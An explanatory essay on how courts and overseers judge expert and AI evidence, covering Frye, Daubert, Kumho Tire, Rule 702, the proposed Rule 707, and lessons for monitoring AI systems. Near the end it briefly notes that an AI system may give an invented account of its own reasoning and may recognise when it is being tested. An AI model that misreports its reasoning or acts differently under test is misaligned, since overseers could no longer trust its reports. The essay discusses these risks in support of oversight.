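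Such forecasts can also be wrong. In 2000 the agency lowered its rating of DEHP, another chemical that causes tumours in rats and mice, because the chemical seemed to act in a way that wasn't relevant to humans. By 2011 researchers had found other ways in which it acts, some of them relevant to humans, and the agency raised the rating again. An explanation helps only as far as it is correct and complete, and an AI system's account of its own judgment may be wrong and may leave things out.

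An overseer without an explanation has to find failures by testing. Before anyone acts on a system's verdicts, she can run it silently on her own cases and compare its verdicts with what happens. This is called local validation, and it is similar to a court asking whether anyone has tested an expert's method in conditions like those of the case. It would have exposed the sepsis model's weakness before any alert reached a nurse, but not the problem with the asthma rule, because the patients would still have been getting their usual care. To find that kind of problem, she needs a randomised trial of the decision itself, or a readable model trained on the same data that gives her an idea of what to look for.

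After that she has to keep checking, because next year's cases may differ. Suppose a system normally makes 5 errors in 100 cases, and she checks 100 cases a month. Luck alone would produce 15 or more errors in fewer than 1 in 1,000 months, so if she finds 15, something has probably changed. A rise from 5 to 7 could easily be luck, so she would need many more cases to notice a slow decline. She can also limit the system to the kinds of cases she has tested it on, as London suggests, and send the rest to a person.

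Monitoring detects a failure only after some of the damage is done. Semmelweis learned from his monthly counts in the autumn of 1847 that more women were dying again, and his theory helped him see why. Without the theory he could have kept counting, but more women would probably have died while he looked for the cause. If even one failure would be too many, monitoring is not enough, and the overseer should either keep to cases very close to those she has tested or wait until someone can explain why the pattern holds.

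## What courts require of experience-based experts and of AI output

Trial judges can't wait until someone explains why a pattern holds, because the parties need a verdict. Courts have spent a century deciding when non-experts should listen to an expert. In the United States, the judge first decides whether the evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury may hear it, and the jury then decides how much weight to give it. Neither usually knows the subject, so both are in much the same position as someone overseeing an AI.

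### From general acceptance to reliability

At James Frye's murder trial, his lawyers wanted an expert to testify that he had passed an early lie detector test, which measured changes in blood pressure. The judge excluded the testimony, and the jury convicted Frye. In 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the judge's decision. It held that the principle behind expert testimony must have "gained general acceptance" in its field, and that physiologists and psychologists had not yet accepted the principle behind this test.

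Under the Frye test, a judge has to find out whether specialists generally accept the science, but doesn't have to understand it. The result depends on who counts as a specialist. If the specialists are people who give lie-detector tests for a living, they will almost certainly accept lie detection. Specialists can also accept a method for generations without measuring how often it fails, as fingerprint examiners did. Conversely, a new AI system may be very accurate before any field has had time to accept it.

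Some states, including New York, still use the Frye test. The Supreme Court replaced it for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about two children with limb defects whose mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and their own unpublished reanalysis of the human data. The Court held that judges must assess for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable, and it suggested that they consider:

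- whether anyone can test the method, and whether anyone has;
- whether other scientists have reviewed it for publication;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether there are standards for how people apply it;
- whether specialists generally accept it.

An AI system that can't explain its answers could still do well on testing and error rates, since both concern results. The Court's majority linked testing to falsifiability, the idea that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, wrote that he was "at a loss" to know what this meant and suspected that some judges would be too.

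The Supreme Court sent the case back, and in 1995 the appeals court excluded most of the families' evidence again. One of its reasons shows how hard it is to get from a general pattern to a single case. The families had to prove that Bendectin had more likely than not harmed these two children, so the court wanted evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk. If R is the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it, the probability that the drug caused the defect in an exposed child who has one is

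(R − 1) / R.

Suppose 10 in 10,000 children have such a defect without the drug and 15 in 10,000 with it. R is then 1.5, and the drug accounts for 5 of the 15 cases, so the probability that it caused any one of those children's defects is a third. The formula assumes that the drug only adds cases and that nobody knows anything else relevant about the child, and under those assumptions a family could prove beyond doubt that a drug is harmful and still lose.

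Two years later, in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), Robert Joiner, an electrician and former smoker, blamed his lung cancer partly on chemicals called PCBs. His experts cited a study in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses. Joiner was an adult with much lower exposure and a different kind of cancer. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's "ipse dixit", or bare say-so. It also held that appeals courts should overturn such rulings only if the trial judge abused their discretion, so two judges can reach opposite decisions about the same expert and both decisions may stand.

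### The tyre analyst

An expert who relies on experience may have little besides their own word to connect the data to the conclusion. The Supreme Court considered such a case in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999). In July 1993 a rear tyre on Patrick Carmichael's minivan blew out, killing one passenger and badly injuring others. The tyre was about five years old, was bald in places, and had at least two poorly repaired punctures. Dennis Carlson, an engineer who had worked at Michelin for ten years and now analysed failed tyres, still concluded that it had been defective.

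Carlson believed that when a tyre's tread separates from the layers beneath it, the usual cause is either a defect or overdeflection, which means running the tyre with too little air or too much weight. He looked for four signs of overdeflection:

- more wear on the tread's shoulder than along its centre;
- a groove where the edge of the tyre had pressed against the rim;
- discoloured or otherwise damaged sidewalls;
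- marks on the rim.

Carlson blamed a defect unless he found at least two of these signs. Carmichael's tyre had traces of all four, but he judged each too slight to matter. The extra wear, for example, was mainly on one shoulder, and he thought overdeflection would have worn both. Anyone could apply his two-sign rule, but the case depended on whether each trace counted as a sign, which only someone with his experience could decide.

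The trial judge excluded Carlson's testimony. The appeals court disagreed, using a comparison from an earlier case. An aeronautical engineer could explain to a jury how bumblebees fly, but a beekeeper with no scientific training who had watched them could testify that they always take off into the wind. The court thought Carlson was like the beekeeper and that the *Daubert* requirements applied only to experts like the engineer.

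The Supreme Court held that judges must screen both scientific and experience-based experts. It accepted that experts may draw conclusions from long experience, but they must be as rigorous in court as they would be in their ordinary work. The justices asked whether Carlson could find out why this tyre had failed by inspecting it by eye and hand, not whether that method works in general, and they saw good reasons for doubt. Carlson claimed he could interpret small differences in wear, yet he couldn't tell from the wear whether the tyre had travelled less than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000. Nobody had shown that other experts used his two-sign rule. The trial judge was therefore entitled to exclude his testimony.

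The Court's example of expertise based purely on experience was a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff. It suggested asking whether others in the field would accept the tester's preparation. A better check would be to ask the tester to identify odours from unlabelled bottles. Carlson could have taken a similar test with 60 failed tyres whose causes of failure engineers had established in other ways. If he had made no mistakes, the 3/n rule would have put his error rate below about 5%, even if he could not explain what made a trace too slight to matter. The Court said judges could ask how often an experience-based method had produced wrong results, but it let them choose which questions to ask.

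### What Rule 702 requires of experience

In 2000 the federal rule-makers wrote these decisions into Rule 702, the rule of evidence on expert testimony. An expert must now have sufficient facts or data, use reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. The rule-makers added in an official note that experience alone may be enough and that in some fields it is the main basis for reliable testimony. But a witness who relies mainly on experience "must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion reached", why it is a sufficient basis for the opinion, and how they have applied it reliably.

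A witness with purely tacit skill can't fully meet these demands. The neonatal nurses who sensed infections before blood tests showed them would have failed at first, because they couldn't say how they knew. They could still have shown that their experience was a sufficient basis for their judgments by reporting how many babies they had cared for and how often they had been right. A judge who insists on hearing how experience led to the conclusion may favour witnesses who can explain their skill persuasively, even though people often describe their own skills wrongly.

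Rule 702 changed again in 2023. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been leaving the rule's requirements for the jury to weigh, so unreliable experts could testify. The amended rule states that the party offering the testimony must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets those requirements.

This is still a modest standard. Suppose a judge is 51% sure that a method is reliable. If it is, its answers are right 90% of the time, and if it isn't, they are right half the time. The judge should then expect the evidence to be right

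0.51 × 90% + 0.49 × 50% = 70.4%

of the time. That may be good enough to put before a jury that will hear other evidence and the other side's objections. An overseer who acts on a claim as soon as she accepts it should require more.

### AI output without an expert

When a testifying expert relies on AI, Rule 702 applies to the expert, and the other side can ask about the software. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert used ChatGPT to help create his report. But a party might also offer AI output without an expert. Someone who knows nothing about how a facial recognition program works could run it and tell the jury that it found a match. Rule 702 doesn't clearly cover this. The hearsay rules don't help much either, because they exist to let the other side cross-examine whoever made a statement, and nobody can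 cross-examine a program.

Law professor Andrea Roth uses the example of Cellebrite, a tool that copies the contents of phones. A plain copy may need no expert, but if the software also infers the owner's key contacts, it does work that an analyst would do. Roth told the rule-makers that a judge could currently admit that inference through a lay witness without applying Rule 702.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The public could comment from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026. The draft applied the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except for the output of simple scientific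 instruments.

The committee had received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the draft outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that promotes free enterprise and limited government, liked the aim but warned that the text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Department of Justice wrote that the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already applied.

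People also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported searching the case law in January 2026 and finding no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. Federal public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, told the committee that such evidence was already coming into their cases. Both could be right, because the search covered only generative AI and a judge may never write an opinion about evidence nobody objects to.

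### How the redraft treats a process nobody can explain

On May 7, 2026, the committee considered a new version, which applies to "artificial intelligence" and requires the proponent to give the other side notice. The proponent must also show that the output will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. Showing this ordinarily requires an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in "exceptional circumstances" the judge may rely on other proof.

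In a draft note, the committee lists what judges should usually look at:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances;
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone could reproduce or audit the output;
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it;
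- whether the opposing party has learned enough about how and why the process works.

The note also covers systems whose results nobody can explain. The judge should usually find that the proponent of such a system's output has not shown the method to be reliable. But the proponent can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

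These instructions make more sense if the expert explains the evidence that the system is reliable, rather than the reasons for its output. Otherwise they seem to conflict, because the proponent normally needs an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and here no expert can. For example, an engineer can say whose faces a network was trained on, who chose the test photographs, and how many matches were wrong, even without knowing which features led the network to match two photographs. On this reading, the redraft would admit machine output that no one can explain on roughly the terms that PCAST proposed for fingerprint examiners.

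The committee doesn't say how low an error rate has to be. If a facial recognition program wrongly matches two different people once in 1,000 comparisons, a match may be strong evidence when the police compare only one suspect. As with fingerprints, a match from a large database is weaker evidence, because a search of a million faces would produce about 1,000 false matches. The judge should therefore ask whether the validation study tested the kind of search the police made, which is part of what "sufficiently similar" ought to mean.

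The note says a machine can be inexplicable because it has "developed the ability to program itself". This is loose, because ordinary training is enough to make a neural network hard to explain. Judges who took the phrase literally might apply this part of the note only to unusual systems, when it should cover nearly all modern ones.

### Should a human expert always have to appear?

The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, had prepared three versions. One would always require an expert to persuade the judge that the output is reliable. Another would also require an expert at trial, so that the other side has someone to cross-examine. The committee preferred the third, which would ordinarily, but not always, require an expert.

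Supporters of a strict requirement worry most about the trial. Jurors can watch a human expert struggle with a hard question, but they may accept a printout without questioning it. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether the other side can meaningfully test admitted AI evidence if there is no expert to cross-examine. The committee shares some of this concern. In its note, it suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it, and points out that opponents could still challenge the output with their own experts or by showing that the system had contradicted itself.

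Opponents of the requirement answer that unbiased validation tests can show that a system is reliable without a witness to vouch for it. They add that AI may one day be able to validate itself, which would make an expert-only rule obsolete. Courts already accept some output without a witness. For example, they take judicial notice of distances from Google Maps, meaning that they treat the distances as established without proof. The redraft would not change that practice.

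If nobody can explain why the system matched two faces, an expert who vouches for the match offers only the say-so that the Court rejected in *Joiner*, and a confident account might persuade jurors without giving them anything to check. But somebody should have to answer questions about how the system was tested, such as whether the developer ran tests that it didn't report and whether the test photographs were as blurred as the one in this case. A written study may not answer these questions, so the case for an expert is strong whenever the other side disputes the validation and much weaker otherwise.

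The Department of Justice preferred no Rule 707, arguing that trial judges can already demand an expert when they need one. The federal defenders wanted a rule because AI was doing work that an expert would normally do. In May the committee unanimously agreed to discuss the middle version further with technical experts and lawyers in the autumn.

That meeting took place in Boston on October 15. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that it opened with a panel on deepfakes, the subject of a separate draft rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project, amid worries about burdens on lawyers and how to define AI. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already put any version more than three years away at the earliest. For now, federal judges must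 use the existing rules. Ontario may adopt rules first. Its Civil Rules Committee expected to have the text of its rules on AI-generated evidence in November, according to Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*.

### Can judges tell good evidence from bad?

Any such rule depends on judges who can assess a validation study. Gatowski and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the Gatekeepers*, surveyed 400 state trial judges across the United States about the *Daubert* considerations. Around nine in ten called falsifiability and error rates useful for deciding what to admit, but only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of either when asked to explain how they would apply it. Most understood peer review and general acceptance, which a judge can assess by relying on what scientists think.

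Rehnquist's suspicion about judges was therefore right, at least for state judges at that time. But the survey tested whether judges could explain the ideas, and a person may be able to recognise a bad study without being able to define falsifiability. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) had tested this more directly by asking Florida judges whether they would admit a psychological study in a harassment case. Some judges received a sound study, and others received a version with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws made no detectable difference to the judges' decisions. Chorn and Kovera (2019) similarly found that the reliability and validity of psychological evidence didn't influence the decisions of judges, lawyers or mock jurors.

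These were written exercises, with no opposing lawyer to point out the flaw. In real trials the opposing lawyer can do that, but seldom does. *Psychological Assessments in Legal Contexts* (Neal et al., 2019) examined 364 tests that psychologists had used in legal cases. Only about 40% had generally favourable technical reviews. Yet lawyers challenged such evidence in only about 5% of the cases in the sample, and about a third of those challenges succeeded. Courts therefore seem to admit a good deal of weak evidence because nobody asks the judge to examine it.

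None of these studies tested judges on AI evidence, and training could help. A judge can learn to ask how many test cases there were and who chose them without learning how a neural network works. It is harder to know whether a difference between the test cases and the case before the court matters.

### Brewer's argument

The legal philosopher Scott Brewer thinks the problem goes deeper than poor training. In *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998), he considers a judge or juror who has to choose between two scientists who disagree. He argues that none of the available methods gives a non-expert good grounds for the choice:

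- She can try to assess the science herself, but she lacks the knowledge.
- She can look for contradictions, but a competent expert who is wrong can still be consistent.
- She can watch how the experts behave, but lawyers choose witnesses who seem trustworthy.
- She can compare credentials, but both sides usually have good ones, and it takes expertise to judge which credentials matter more.

Brewer concludes that her choice is arbitrary whichever scientist she picks. He thinks this is unreliable and also unjust, because people who lose a case are owed a decision based on reasons, a requirement he calls intellectual due process. He proposes that people with scientific training make the legal decision.

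Two sources of evidence on Goldman's list, independent agreement and track records, don't fit easily into Brewer's argument. An overseer can give two AI systems 300 questions and compare their answers with a sealed key without understanding the questions. If one system gets 290 right and the other 200, her preference for the first isn't arbitrary, and she can give a reason for it, though the reason concerns the systems rather than the subject.

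Brewer's problem returns when someone has to decide whether a test was relevant. Suppose a program that identifies forged paintings does very well on Dutch portraits, and a court wants to use it on a French landscape. If two art historians disagree about whether the difference matters, the judge again has to choose between experts. An overseer can often avoid this by drawing her test cases at random from the same stream as the cases she will use the system on. Random selection makes the two sets similar, so she doesn't need an expert to tell her they are. She still has to consider whether the stream will change and whether the system can recognise a test.

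### What carries over to AI oversight

The rule that the proponent must prove reliability suits AI oversight well. A company that wants others to rely on its system has the system, the training data and all the test results, including any it would prefer not to publish. The company would gain by withholding these if the overseer had to prove the system unreliable, but when the company has the burden of proof, missing evidence counts against it.

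The level of proof should depend on the stakes, though. If accepting a true claim gains B and accepting a false one costs L, and rejecting a claim gains and costs nothing, the overseer does better by accepting when the probability that it is true exceeds

L / (L + B).

The courts' standard of "more likely than not" fits cases where accepting a wrong claim would do as much harm as accepting a correct one would do good. If the harm would be nine times the benefit, an overseer should require a 90% probability that the claim is correct.

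The redraft's questions about similar circumstances and access for opponents are also useful, especially together, because opponents with access can test whether a system works in the circumstances at issue. Epic's sepsis model looked much weaker once researchers outside the company tested it on their own hospital's patients. The overseer could require such access before considering a claim. A company may object that this would expose its secrets, but testers only need to submit cases and see the answers, not copy the model.

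Courts mostly decide single cases. Carmichael's accident happened once, and his family deserved a correct answer about that one tyre. An overseer who uses an AI system to choose among hundreds of small experiments can plan for 5% of the answers to be wrong. The system's average performance is often what matters to her, so she can rely on statistical evidence that would leave a judge uneasy. She loses that advantage when she has to make one large, irreversible decision.

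Courts can also leave much of the search for flaws to the opposing side, which wants to win. An overseer often hears only from the company, and no one else has a reason to pay for a thorough attack on its claims. She may have to create an opponent, for example by paying an outside team for each serious failure it finds. The low rate of challenges to psychological tests suggests that allowing objections isn't enough.

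Finally, the courts built their methods around human witnesses, who take an oath, risk punishment for lying and have a reputation to protect. An AI system has no comparable stake in telling the truth. An overseer can question a language model, but its account of its own reasoning may be invented. However, she can also ask a fresh copy the same question with one detail changed, or test the model on 1,000 cases overnight, whereas Carlson's critics could only ask him to explain himself.
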